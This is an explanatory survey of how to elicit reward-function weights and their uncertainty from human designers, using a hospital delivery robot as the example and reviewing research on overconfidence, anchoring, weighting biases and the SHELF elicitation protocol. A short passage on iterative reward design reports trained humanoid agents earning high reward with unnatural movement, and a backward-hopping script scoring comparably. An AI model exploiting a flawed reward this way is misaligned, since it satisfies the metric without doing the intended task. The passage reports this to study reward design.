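Designers in a hospital may know nothing about machine learning. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) recruited people online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen of them watched videos of a robot or a self-driving car and tried to specify what they saw both as a list of facts that should be true at the end and as a table of points for actions. They got 53% of the point tables and 82% of the lists wrong. In two follow-ups with different videos or a simpler table, participants got a third of the point tables wrong.

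The novices and Booth's experts both failed 53% of the time, but their tasks were too different for us to tell whether training helps. The novices had to reproduce one behaviour in a predictable world, while the experts' rewards had to work in every layout and with random bouts of thirst.

In a pilot with three people, novices writing point tables doubted themselves, and one said "I'm very bad at this". Most participants in the later studies thought goals were the easier format, but in the main study participants made more mistakes with goals than with points. So if a designer tells an interviewer that a question was easy, that is weak evidence that she answered it well.

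Language models increasingly do the tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems in which a model writes a reward, a program trains an agent on it, and the model revises the reward after seeing the results. The researchers tried 30 ideas for improving such systems, many of them their own, and only four clearly helped. Expert intuition was a poor guide to what would work, although nobody had recorded in advance how confident the researchers were in each idea.

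They also found faults in rewards that other researchers had published as benchmarks. In two tasks, a simulated humanoid was supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the two researchers who rated the recordings judged the movement of all nine unnatural. A simple script that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards could earn a comparable reward.

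A hospital designer who uses such a system might approve x = 5 after watching a few deliveries, without having thought about the number. Asking her how sure she is of 5 would then make little sense. It would be better to start by asking about the deliveries she watched and what she liked about them.

### Ranges that are too narrow

The evidence on how sure people are comes mostly from questions with known answers, such as dates, distances and market returns. In a typical experiment, people give a low and a high value and say they are 90% sure that the truth lies between them. If they were calibrated, about 90% of these ranges would contain the truth. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) puts the usual figure at about 50%. The ranges are too narrow for the stated confidence, which psychologists call overprecision.

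Professionals are overconfident too. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of US stock market returns from senior finance executives over ten years. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return 36% of the time. All the executives surveyed in a given quarter forecast the same return, so their ranges were tested against only a few dozen outcomes, but the gap between 80% and 36% is very large.

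Suppose the hospital designer gives a best guess of 6 for x and says she is 90% sure it lies between 3 and 12. Suppose also that her beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that x is as likely to be half her guess as double it. If she is like the people in the experiments, she should be only 50% sure of the range from 3 to 12, and her 90% range should run from about 1 to 33.

| | Taken at her word | If 3 to 12 deserves only 50% |
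|---|---|---|
| Middle value of x | 6 | 6 |
| 90% range | 3 to 12 | about 1 to 33 |
| Average x | 6.6 | 10.2 |
| Robot's choice when a detour adds 8 minutes | corridor | detour |

Her best guess is the same in both columns, but the robot changes its route because a wider distribution of this shape puts more probability on very high values. Overprecision about x therefore makes the robot pass close to people too readily and learn too slowly.

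The finding may not carry over to the designer. She presumably knows more about her own priorities than a student knows about the date of a battle, which might make her ranges better. But the student can look up the answer afterwards, while the designer may never find out that her range was too narrow, and every delivery that goes smoothly will look like confirmation. The way an interviewer asks for a range also changes how narrow it is, so the 50% figure shouldn't be applied to her automatically.

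### First numbers and vivid incidents

Anchoring is people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen, even when they know the number is irrelevant. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

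Experience offers limited protection against anchoring. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, to determine the prosecutor's demand in an invented shoplifting case. Those who rolled 9 proposed sentences averaging about 8 months, and those who rolled 3 about 5 months.

A reward designer is much more justified in staying near the first number, since she chose it herself and may have had reasons. That also makes anchoring hard to detect. Suppose a colleague had left a default of x = 40 in the file instead of 5. If the default pulled her answer as strongly as the wheel did, she would give the interviewer a number about 13 minutes higher, just as sincerely and perhaps with the same narrow range around it. Booth's participants often started from 1 for the best state and −1 for the worst,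 and fitted everything else in between. That looks like anchoring on a convention, but the experiment did not vary the starting numbers, so it can't show that.

Availability is the tendency to judge something as more frequent when examples of it come to mind easily. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) that people thought tornadoes, which get into the news, killed more Americans than asthma did, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

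In the hospital, this would affect x by changing what the designer expects to follow a close pass. If a robot knocked over a patient last month, she will easily imagine another fall and may give 30. If she has only watched test runs where everybody stepped aside, she may give 2. Her answers could differ this much even if her view of how much patients matter stayed the same. An interviewer can partly correct for this by showing her the incident log before asking. Correcting for biases in how she judges the importance of a fall is a separate problem that depends on which quantities the interviewer asks about.

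AI researchers have begun to take such biases into account, but mostly by borrowing them from psychology. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose giving less weight to a rater's choice when a language model judges that it probably reflects a bias such as anchoring. To test this, they built training data in which the biased answer usually beat the correct one by three to one. They assumed that ratio, so an interviewer can't use it to estimate how often real raters, let alone reward designers, fall for these biases.

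### What expertise changes

Earlier in the example, one designer had run delivery robots in several hospitals and was very sure of 5, while the other would accept anything from 1 to 40. It seems natural to trust the first designer's range more because of that experience. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether experts' ranges deserve more trust by asking information technology professionals and university students for 90% ranges for facts about the IT industry and the university. Each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other.

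The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth than the novices', but they were also narrower, which offset that advantage. As a result, experts and novices were about equally overconfident. When asked to predict this result, both groups wrongly expected the experts to be much better calibrated.

If that holds for rewards, the experienced designer's 5 is probably a better guess than the novice's, but an interviewer should still widen her range and not assume she is better calibrated because she knows more. Professionals who do become well calibrated, such as weather forecasters, usually get prompt, unambiguous feedback on many similar forecasts. A designer who has installed robots in four hospitals has had plenty of feedback on whether robots arrive on time, but very little on whether 5 was the right penalty for a close pass.

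Individual differences may matter more than job titles. In the 2025 experiment by Muslimani and colleagues, three of the 11 participants chose the better reward every time without the agreement score, while six others took longer and did worse without it. The results don't show whether the three knew they were good at the task.

### Nobody has yet scored a designer's confidence

No study appears to have asked reward designers for a range or a probability and then checked it. Muslimani and colleagues came closest in 2025. After each set of choices, they asked participants how confident they were in their selection, along with questions about effort and frustration. But their discussion of the results focuses on overall workload and does not compare participants' confidence with their accuracy. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters recorded their confidence in judging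 the agents' behaviour, not in writing a reward.

The rest of the evidence on designers is also narrower than it looks. Knox or Booth is an author of four of the six studies of human-written or machine-written rewards covered here, and two of the six use the same Hungry-Thirsty grid. The participants were mostly students and researchers who spent about an hour on a toy problem. Their errors were large enough that similar errors in real projects would not be surprising, but nobody can say how much to widen the range given by a designer who has spent two years on one robot.

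An experiment to find out would be easy to run. Booth's participants could also have estimated how likely their reward was to produce the right behaviour when the food and water were in opposite corners. Since 47% of the rewards did, an average estimate of 80% would have meant the group was overconfident by 33 percentage points. That would measure how sure designers are that they have translated a known goal correctly. To measure how sure they are of the goal itself, an experimenter would have to compare many designers' ranges for quantities like x with their own later verdicts.

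## Choosing which quantities to ask about

The hospital designer's reward has two features, minutes of delay and close passes, and so far only their relative weight has been uncertain. An interviewer should first ask whether those two features cover what she cares about. The interviewer can then ask how important each feature is, how much of one she would give up for the other, or which of two deliveries she expects to prefer. She can give quite different weights depending on which of these questions she is asked.

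### Objectives before weights

People are bad at listing what they want, even for decisions they know well. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list every objective relevant to choosing a business school, a choice they had all made recently. The students then saw 28 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked which of the ticked ones they had already thought of. On average, the 62 who completed the exercise correctly had thought of 6.0 of the objectives that mattered to them and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw them.

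Ticking a box is easy, so some of those 7.6 objectives probably mattered very little. But when the students ranked their ten most important objectives, they had missed four of the ten on average. Of the 62 students, 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the most important one.

The hospital designer might list being fast and not frightening patients. If she then saw a list that nurses and porters had helped to write, she might add noise at night, blocked doorways and the time staff spend freeing a stuck robot. The interviewer should get her own list first, since a ready-made one may stop her thinking of anything else. It may also help to ask her to imagine that the hospital has withdrawn the robot after a year, and to write down why. She might think of the robot carrying an infection between wards, which she would not have thought to call an objective.

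Shi and Knox's August 2026 framework starts with objectives, then moves to features and finally to weights. They ask why each item on the list is important. In their car example, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time. The hospital designer, if asked why close passes matter, would name the fear and falls that close passes stand in for.

To choose the features, Shi and Knox draw a diagram of which quantities cause which and look for the cheapest set of measurements that covers the list. A quantity is covered if the designer measures it or if all its direct causes are covered. For example, counting close passes would cover falls if only close passes caused them, but if the robot's wet wheels also cause falls, the designer needs another measurement. The method also helps her avoid penalising the same harm twice under different names.

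The set of quantities that takes the least effort to ask about will often consist of stand-ins, and people may misjudge how much a stand-in matters. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, describe an experiment on pollution control in which participants gave too much weight to emissions compared with the illness that emissions cause. A designer may likewise set a higher penalty when asked about close passes than when asked about fear and falls, so both are worth asking about. Shi and Knox report no trials with users, so it's unclear how well people manage any of these steps.

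### Why questions about weights cannot find a missing feature

Something will probably still be missing from the list, and no number of questions about the listed weights will reveal it. Suppose the designer also cares about noise on sleeping wards, which she has forgotten to mention. The interviewer describes two deliveries, A and B, by their minutes of delay (d) and close passes (p). If z is the number of noisy moments and n is what each one costs in her true objective, the difference in true reward is

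R(A) − R(B) = −(d_A − d_B) − x(p_A − p_B) − n(z_A − z_B)

The descriptions leave out noise, so she will presumably imagine both deliveries as equally noisy, which makes the last term zero. Her answers will then be the same whether n is 0 or 50. A thousand more such questions could determine x very precisely without providing any information about n.

If the recordings differ in noise, the noise can distort the other weights. For example, if detours tend to go past sleeping patients, the designer will reject many of them because of the noise, and a system that models only delay and close passes will infer that x is low. The only sign of the missing feature would be a set of choices that no value of x can explain. Shi and Knox construct each question so that either answer is consistent with all the earlier ones. They list this as an advantage, but it prevents that sign from appearing.

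It is more useful to ask what else she would want to know before choosing between A and B. The interviewer can also ask how likely it is that the most serious complaint in the robot's first year will concern something not on the list. An answer of 2% would be hard to believe, given how much Bond's students missed. If she says 30%, the interviewer can roughly record this by spreading 70% of the probability over objectives built from the listed features and reserving the rest for objectives that include something else. The reserved 30% doesn't identify what is missing, but it can be a reason for the robot to ask before acting in unfamiliar situations.

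### Importance without a range

The quickest way to get weights is to have the designer share 100 points between speed and keeping away from people. Suppose she gives 50 to each. On a ward where deliveries differ by up to 30 minutes and 3 close passes, that could mean that 30 minutes matter as much as 3 passes, so x is 10. On a ward where they differ by up to 10 minutes and 10 passes, the same answer makes x equal to 1. In general,

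x = (points for close passes / points for delay) × (range of delay / range of close passes)

People tend to neglect an attribute's range when they judge its importance. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, told 34 students about someone who was comparing three cars that did between 10 and 30 miles per gallon and considered mileage twice as important as the car's weight. The experimenters then doubled every car's mileage, which doubled the range, so the importance ratio should have risen from 2:1 to 4:1. But 24 of the students saw no need to change it, and only five gave the right answer.

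In their other experiment, 20 students weighted the features of apartments and of sites for gas plants, then did so again after the range of one feature changed. Only one of the 40 revised weights was correct, although the errors changed which option came out best in just three cases. The errors would matter more in a robot, because it would apply a wrong weight to thousands of routes, including many that are almost equally good.

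Swing weighting includes the range in the question. The interviewer describes the worst delivery on the ward, 30 minutes late with 3 close passes, and asks the designer whether she would rather eliminate the delay or the passes. She picks the delay, which gets 100 points. She then says that eliminating the passes would be worth 60% as much, so they get 60 points. A minute of delay is therefore worth 100/30 = 3.3 points and a close pass is worth 60/3 = 20, so x is 6.

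Fischer compared several methods of eliciting weights in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). Participants weighed a job's salary, which ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, against its holidays, which ranged from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports Fischer's results on an index where 0 means people ignored the change in range and 1 means they adjusted fully. Direct ratings of importance scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78.

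So swing weighting helps a great deal but doesn't solve the problem. In Monat's example, a car buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on mileage, performance and style. The Cavalier costs $15,900, and the Accord costs $16,100 but is better in every other way. If the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0, and the buyer ignores how small the price difference is, the Cavalier wins by 7 points to 3. If the buyer fully adjusts the weights for that small difference, the Accord wins by about 8 to 2. With the weights Monat calculated for an index of 0.62, the Cavalier still wins narrowly, by 5.07 to 4.94.

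Monat prefers that people rate importance on scales that run from the worst to the best they can imagine. That may suit someone buying a car, but few designers have a clear idea of the worst possible delivery. The interviewer can instead repeat the swing question with different ranges. If x is 6, then for a delivery with a 10-minute delay and 10 close passes, eliminating the passes should get 100 points and eliminating the delay about 17. If the designer gives the delay 50, the implied x is 2.

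The interviewer should then show her the conflict. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) reports that people who had to resolve similar inconsistencies in their judgements about health raised no serious objections, and that their answers to different kinds of question then agreed better. If the designer can't decide between 2 and 6, her range for x should include both.

### Splitting one concern into several

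How an interviewer divides up the list can also change the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weigh three objectives and varied how many features described each one. Objectives described in more detail got more weight under several weighting techniques. According to Marttunen and colleagues' review, this splitting bias has appeared even when experimenters told participants to avoid it.

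Suppose the designer starts by dividing her 100 points equally among the quantities listed. If the list has only delay and disturbance to people, each gets 50. If the interviewer splits disturbance into close passes, noise and blocked doorways, those three get 75 points in total and delay gets 25. Disturbance now counts three times as much as delay, although nothing about the hospital has changed. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* presents a method for correcting weights, based on the conjecture that people start from equal shares and adjust too little.

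A standard correction could make one designer's weights worse, however. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) points out that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights and do not describe individuals. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), found that splitting could lower a weight as well as raise it. Marttunen and colleagues analysed 61 real environmental and energy decisions and found that the structure of the list seemed to affect the weights, but they found no general tendency to weigh everything equally. The interviewer would do better to ask the designer about disturbance as a whole, then about its parts, and have her reconcile the totals.

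### Minutes per close pass

Asking directly for x, the trade-off ratio, avoids sharing out points, but the designer may still give too little weight to amounts. Baron cites a study in which people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that cut their risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. Similarly, if the designer would accept 6 minutes to avoid one pass and 9 minutes to avoid three, her x could be 6 or 3, depending on which answer is used to calculate it.

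People also judge an amount by its share of some larger total. In Baron's own experiment, 53 people said how much longer they would travel to buy something more cheaply. Their answers implied that an hour was worth about $40 when they were buying a CD player and about $76 when they were buying a television that cost three times as much. The designer may similarly accept a longer detour on an hour-long delivery than on a ten-minute one. She might have a good reason, such as short deliveries being more urgent, but then urgency belongs on the list of features.

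The weights people give also depend on which attribute they are asked to adjust. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026), 336 people weighed rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. When participants adjusted their most important attribute until it balanced each of the others, their second most important attribute got 27% of the weight. It got 33% when they adjusted the other attributes to balance the least important. The researchers think people start from the worst level of whatever they are adjusting and stop too soon.

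If that is right, "How many minutes would you accept to avoid one close pass?" will produce too low an x, because the designer starts from zero minutes and stops early. "How many close passes would you accept to save 30 minutes?" will produce too high an x for the same reason. The interviewer should ask both. Sun and colleagues recommend combining answers from opposite directions, and their combined weights were less extreme. Almost any compromise would be less extreme, though, so this does not show that the combined weights are closer to what people want.

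### Predicting her own choices

Mikkola and colleagues distinguish questions about a model's parameters, such as x, from questions about things a person can observe, such as which delivery she prefers. Statisticians call the first structural elicitation, and the main form of the second is predictive elicitation. Bockting and Bürkner's *elicito* (2025) presents software that handles both. When someone describes a parameter directly, the software only has to fit a distribution to her answers. When she makes predictions, it also has to work out which distribution over the parameters would produce those predictions.

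With a single weight, an interviewer can do this by hand. Suppose the designer forecasts which she would choose after watching recordings of a close pass and a detour that avoids it. She gives herself an 85% chance of preferring a 3-minute detour, 40% for an 8-minute one and 10% for a 25-minute one. If she always chooses according to her x, she will prefer the 8-minute detour exactly when x is above 8, so her forecast implies P(x > 8) = 40%.

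The designer may also expect to make occasional mistakes. If she expects to choose against her own x 10% of the time, and p is the probability that x exceeds the length of the detour, her forecast should be 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Solving for p gives a different distribution than treating the forecast itself as p.

| Value of x | If she never slips | If she slips 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 15% | 6% |
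| 3 to 8 | 45% | 56% |
| 8 to 25 | 30% | 38% |
| Above 25 | 10% | 0% |

If slips alone explain her last forecast, there is no longer any chance of a very high x, and that chance has a large effect on the average. The interviewer should therefore ask whether her 10% means that she might really value a close pass that highly or only that she might misjudge the recordings.

Even if she makes no mistakes, many distributions fit these three answers. The 10% above 25 might lie near 30, where it adds about 3 to the average x, or near 300, where it adds 30. Bockting and Bürkner advise running the search from several starting points and showing the person the different distributions it finds. If some look implausible to her, the interviewer needs to ask more questions, in this case about a 60-minute detour.

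Predictions are easier to understand than weights but generally reveal less about the weights, so the interviewer has to choose cases carefully. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that decisions reveal how a person trades one kind of mistake against another only if the right decision is uncertain. Nobody would quarantine a traveller after a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision doesn't reveal how anyone weighs freedom against public health. The number of decisions a learner needs is proportional to 1/(pε), where ε is the error it can tolerate and p is how densely the cases cluster around the point where the person switches from one decision to the other.

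The interviewer could therefore describe a corridor where a close pass might happen, and a detour of 2 minutes. If the designer switches to the detour once the chance of a close pass exceeds 40%, her x is 2/0.4 = 5. But people judge hypothetical gambles poorly. Baron notes that they seem to treat probabilities between 0 and 1 as more alike than they are, so her 40% may partly reflect this error. Laidlaw and Russell, whose results are about decisions people actually make, warn that answers to hypothetical comparisons may be less accurate.

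Some evidence suggests that inferring weights from other judgements reduces the errors people make when stating weights directly. Weber and colleagues found less splitting bias when they derived weights from judgements of whole options. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, range neglect was weaker for weights derived by regression than for ratios people stated directly. The interviewer can also check predictions against the designer's later verdicts. A sensible interview would use trade-off questions in both directions to find roughly where x lies, then ask for predictions around that region. Bare importance ratings are useful mainly for deciding which features to discuss first.

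### Uncertainty about several weights at once

Suppose the designer adds waking a patient to the list and lets y be the number of minutes she would accept to avoid it. Mikkola and colleagues point out that asking about one parameter at a time is not enough, because conclusions depend on how the parameters vary together. Say x and y are each equally likely to be 5 or 15. A delivery with one close pass and one woken patient then has an average penalty of 20, whether or not x and y are linked, so a robot that maximises expected reward and never learns would need only the averages.

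The link matters once the robot starts to learn. Evidence that x is 15 shows that y is also 15 if the two are always high or low together, but leaves the expected value of y at 10 if they are independent. The link also matters to a cautious robot, because the delivery has a 50% chance of a penalty of 30 if the weights are linked and a 25% chance if they are independent.

The interviewer can ask the designer whether finding out that x was 15 would change her view of y. If not, separate distributions are enough. If it would, she needs to describe y twice, once supposing that x is 5 and once supposing that it is 15, and the joint distribution is

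P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

This soon becomes too much work. Mikkola and colleagues note that one common method needs d(d + 1)/2 numbers to describe the spreads of d weights and the correlations between them, or 3 numbers for two weights and 55 for ten. Choosing different quantities can sometimes avoid the extra questions. The designer may be unsure of both x and y because she doesn't know how much a minute of delay matters, yet be fairly sure that waking a patient is half as bad as a close pass. The interviewer can then ask for separate distributions for x and the ratio y/x.

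A Dirichlet distribution is a convenient choice for weights that are positive and add up to 1. Its density is proportional to

w₁^(a₁ − 1) × w₂^(a₂ − 1) × … × wₖ^(aₖ − 1)

The average of each weight is mᵢ = aᵢ/A, where A is the sum of the a's, and its variance is mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)/(A + 1). Suppose the designer's swing weights for delay, close passes and woken patients average 50%, 30% and 20%. If A is 10, their standard deviations are about 15, 14 and 12 percentage points. If A is 100, the standard deviations are 5 points or less.

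The interviewer therefore needs only the average for each weight and one number, A, for how sure the designer is. But because A applies to every weight, a Dirichlet distribution cannot describe a designer who is sure how close passes compare with woken patients but unsure how either compares with delay. It suits a designer who is about equally sure of all her swing weights and who would not change her mind about the ratio between two of them if she learned the size of a third.

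Making the weights add up to 1 also sets a scale and, like fixing the penalty for a close pass, can switch the robot from the 8-minute detour to the corridor. Under the unsure designer's beliefs, the weights on one minute and one close pass would average 0.19 and 0.81, so a close pass would count for only 4.3 minutes instead of 10.7. If the designer is sure how bad a minute of delay is, the interviewer should rescale each candidate set of weights so that a minute counts as 1 point before anyone averages them.

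## Interviewing one designer and fitting a distribution

Once the designer and her interviewer have agreed to ask about x, the number of minutes of delay worth accepting to avoid one close pass, the designer has to express her uncertainty about x as probabilities. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) sets out steps for doing this. In the full version, several experts first work alone, then meet to reach a joint judgement. A single designer needs only the first stage. A scientist can even act as her own interviewer, as O'Hagan points out in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*.

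SHELF's developers designed it for questions of fact. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) leave value judgements and preferences out of their review of SHELF and similar protocols, and they don't count an exercise with a single expert as structured. An interview about x therefore uses a procedure made for a related problem, and some steps need changing.

### Evidence, wording and practice

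The first step is to compile an evidence dossier. The client drafts it, the experts add anything missing, and everyone reviews it again on the day of the interview so that a vivid recent case doesn't outweigh the rest. The hospital designer's dossier would hold the incident log, delivery times, nurses' reports about late medicines, and recordings of ordinary close passes as well as the one that ended in a fall. The interviewer should leave out the 5 from her reward file. She will remember it anyway, but there is no reason to remind her of it just before the first question.

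The interviewer then writes down exactly what x means, and the designer has to agree to the definition. For example, x might be "the delay to a routine daytime delivery that I would accept to avoid one pass within half a metre of a patient, as I will judge it on 1 March after watching these fifty recordings".

Training comes next, usually with a practice question. The European Food Safety Authority once emailed experts detailed instructions instead of training them. According to O'Hagan, their answers showed that they had not read the instructions or had not fully understood them.

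GSK used SHELF for more than 30 drug studies in 2015 and 2016. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* describes experts who, even in live sessions, misunderstood quartiles, the values that divide a distribution into four equally likely parts. Some of their answers produced U-shaped curves that looked nothing like what they believed. The hospital designer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose she thinks x is probably near 5 and almost certainly between 1 and 40. If she takes "lower quartile" to mean "a low value", she might answer 1.5, and then 30 for the upper quartile. Those answers put a quarter of her probability between 30 and 40, which makes each minute in that range two and a half times as likely as each minute in the teens.

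Hanea and colleagues know of no formal study showing that training improves judgements under these protocols, apart from some work with undergraduates. But when misunderstandings are this large, an interviewer would be unwise to skip the training.

The practice session should also make clear which uncertainty the designer should report. GSK's experts tended to confuse their uncertainty about a drug's true effect with chance variation in any one trial, so their training described the true effect as the result of an infinitely large trial. The designer's verdicts vary too, since she may accept a longer detour on a quiet morning than on a frantic evening. She could describe that variation accurately and still have little idea whether her average is 4 or 14. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, studied judgements that involve both kinds of uncertainty.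 They found that people reproduced the spread of real outcomes fairly well but allowed too little for their own ignorance.

When data were scarce, GSK's experts also tended to describe the effect they hoped to see. This is a mistake when estimating a drug's effect. But a designer who says 20 because a caring hospital ought to accept 20 may be giving evidence about her objective, since her considered judgement could well move toward 20. The interviewer should ask whether 20 is the number she would be proud of or the one she expects to choose on 1 March.

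### Limits, then the median, then the quartiles

In SHELF, the interviewer first asks the designer for a lower and an upper plausible limit, chosen so that she would be very surprised to find x outside them. Suppose she writes down 1 and 40. The interviewer then asks her to imagine that an analyst has gone through her March verdicts and reports that x is 45. The limit can stay if her first thought is that the analyst has made a mistake, but 40 is too low if she can imagine having underestimated how much close passes would bother her. Experts in a group also hear the lowest and highest limits that anyone gave and can widen their own. A designer interviewed alone has no other limits to compare with hers, so the interviewer has to question her limits more closely.

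Starting with the limits makes her consider the whole range before she commits to a favourite value. SHELF attaches no exact probability to the limits, and O'Hagan has some evidence that doing so would be pointless. He told people on a training course that a taxi ride to Heathrow takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. He then asked some for a time they were 95% sure the ride would not exceed, and others for a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. The first answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. This was one small class, but the result suggests that people hear "95%" as "very likely".

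The designer next gives her median, the value that x is equally likely to be above or below. If she would rather bet on "above 5" than on "below 5", her median is higher than 5. Suppose she settles on 5. She then divides each half into two equally likely parts. If she would think x equally likely to be above or below 2.5 on learning that it was below 5, and equally likely to be above or below 10 on learning that it was above 5, her quartiles are 2.5 and 10. SHELF also allows tertiles, which divide the range into three equally likely parts.

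The interviewer never suggests a number during these steps. In another of his classroom experiments, O'Hagan asked about 180 people how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely it was that it had counted more than 2 million. On average, those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both. Asking the designer whether she would prefer a 25-minute detour could influence her in the same way, so questions about particular detours should wait until she has given her own numbers.

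O'Hagan expects the pull of the two limits on the median to cancel out, but that is less convincing when one limit is much farther from the median than the other. Halfway between 1 and 40 is 20.5, so a designer who adjusts too little from both limits could give a median well above 5. It may help to mark the limits on a scale where each step doubles the value, because the halfway point there is about 6.

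### Chips in bins

GSK's interviewers came to prefer another SHELF technique, the roulette method, which they found more intuitive and less open to misunderstanding. The expert sees a row of about ten bins, each covering part of the plausible range, and stacks chips in them to show how likely each part is. With 20 chips, each represents a 5% probability. GSK's trainers also show lopsided examples, because many experts feel obliged to build a symmetrical bell curve.

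SHELF's guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles. When people place chips in bins, they are tempted to arrange them into a pleasing shape, and they tend to spread probability too evenly across the bins. O'Hagan asked a class how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Students who saw a single bottom category, "less than 60", gave it 7.7% on average, while those who saw it split in two gave the two parts a combined 10.4%. The difference was in the expected direction, but the class was too small to prove anything.

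This tendency could matter a lot for x. Ten equal bins between 1 and 40 are each about 4 minutes wide, so half of the designer's probability belongs in the first one. If her beliefs average 8.5 minutes and she drifts a fifth of the way towards an even spread, the average rises to 10.9 minutes. With five bins that double in width (1.25 to 2.5, 2.5 to 5 and so on up to 40), the same drift raises it only to about 9.

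### How the form of the question changes the width

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formats by what the interviewer fixes in advance. With chips, the interviewer sets ranges of values and the expert gives the probability of each, whereas with quartiles the probabilities are already set and the expert gives the values that match them.

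The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) often uses a four-step format that fixes neither. The interviewer asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and finally how sure the expert is that the truth lies between the two limits. Say the designer answers 2, 12, 5 and 70%. An analyst who wants an 80% range can stretch each side in proportion:

lower limit = 5 − (5 − 2) × 80/70 ≈ 1.6

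upper limit = 5 + (12 − 5) × 80/70 = 13

The rule is crude. If she had been only 40% sure, it would have put the lower limit at −1, and a negative penalty rewards the robot for close passes. "Best guess" is also ambiguous when beliefs are lopsided. For the curve that fits the designer's quartiles, the most likely value is 1.7, the median is 5 and the average is 8.5, and she could sincerely give any of them as her best guess. SHELF avoids this ambiguity by asking for the median.

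Several experiments have tested whether changing the form of the question reduces overprecision. Soll and Klayman, in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), compared asking for a range in one go with asking separately for its low and high ends. They suggested that people who answer twice also search their memory twice. Mandelkern and a co-author quote figures from a comparison of this kind, in which people's 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave a single range and 57% when they gave the two ends separately. People were therefore still badly overconfident when asked for each end separately.

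In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) compared the four-step format with a three-step version in which the interviewer sets the confidence level. Their three studies involved 21, 24 and 34 experts on infectious disease or ecology. The researchers found that 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, much better than in earlier studies. The four-step format beat the three-step one by 0.61 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be negligible or very large.

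In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the whole range of possible answers into bins and asked people to give each bin a probability. They calculated a 90% range from these probabilities and compared it with the 90% ranges that people gave directly. The table shows how often each kind of range contained the true answer.

| What people estimated | Range given directly | Range worked out from bins |
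|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month later (103 people) | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month later (116 people) | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected (334 people) | 54% | 77% |

The bins did not bring people's ranges any closer to the right answer. In the presidents quiz, the bins doubled the average width of the ranges, from 18 years to 36. The two temperature experiments are weaker evidence than they look, because everyone was forecasting almost the same few days, and the 29% comes from only 24 people. In Pittsburgh, asking separately for the two ends of the range did no better than asking for both at once, contrary to what Soll and Klayman's result would suggest.

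Haran and colleagues think the bins make people consider values they would otherwise overlook. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suggested that people may instead feel they ought to put something in most of the bins they see. In ten preregistered studies, people predicted the results of sports games or other participants' preferences. Some then filled in bins, and everyone's confidence was measured in the same way, with ratings, stated probabilities or bets. Filling in bins usually raised confidence, although Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite, apparently because assigning probabilities reinforced what people already believed. Haran and colleagues had also found that people gave wider ranges after practising with bins, but Hu and Simmons could not replicate this.

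Both sets of results can be right, because a designer who fills in bins may produce a wider distribution on paper and still end up more confident in 5. Since the robot receives only the distribution, the extra width may help whatever caused it. But if the designer felt obliged to fill the bins, the width depends on which bins the interviewer offered. If the last bin runs from 60 to 80 minutes and she puts one of her 20 chips there because it looks empty, that chip alone contributes 3.5 minutes to the average x.

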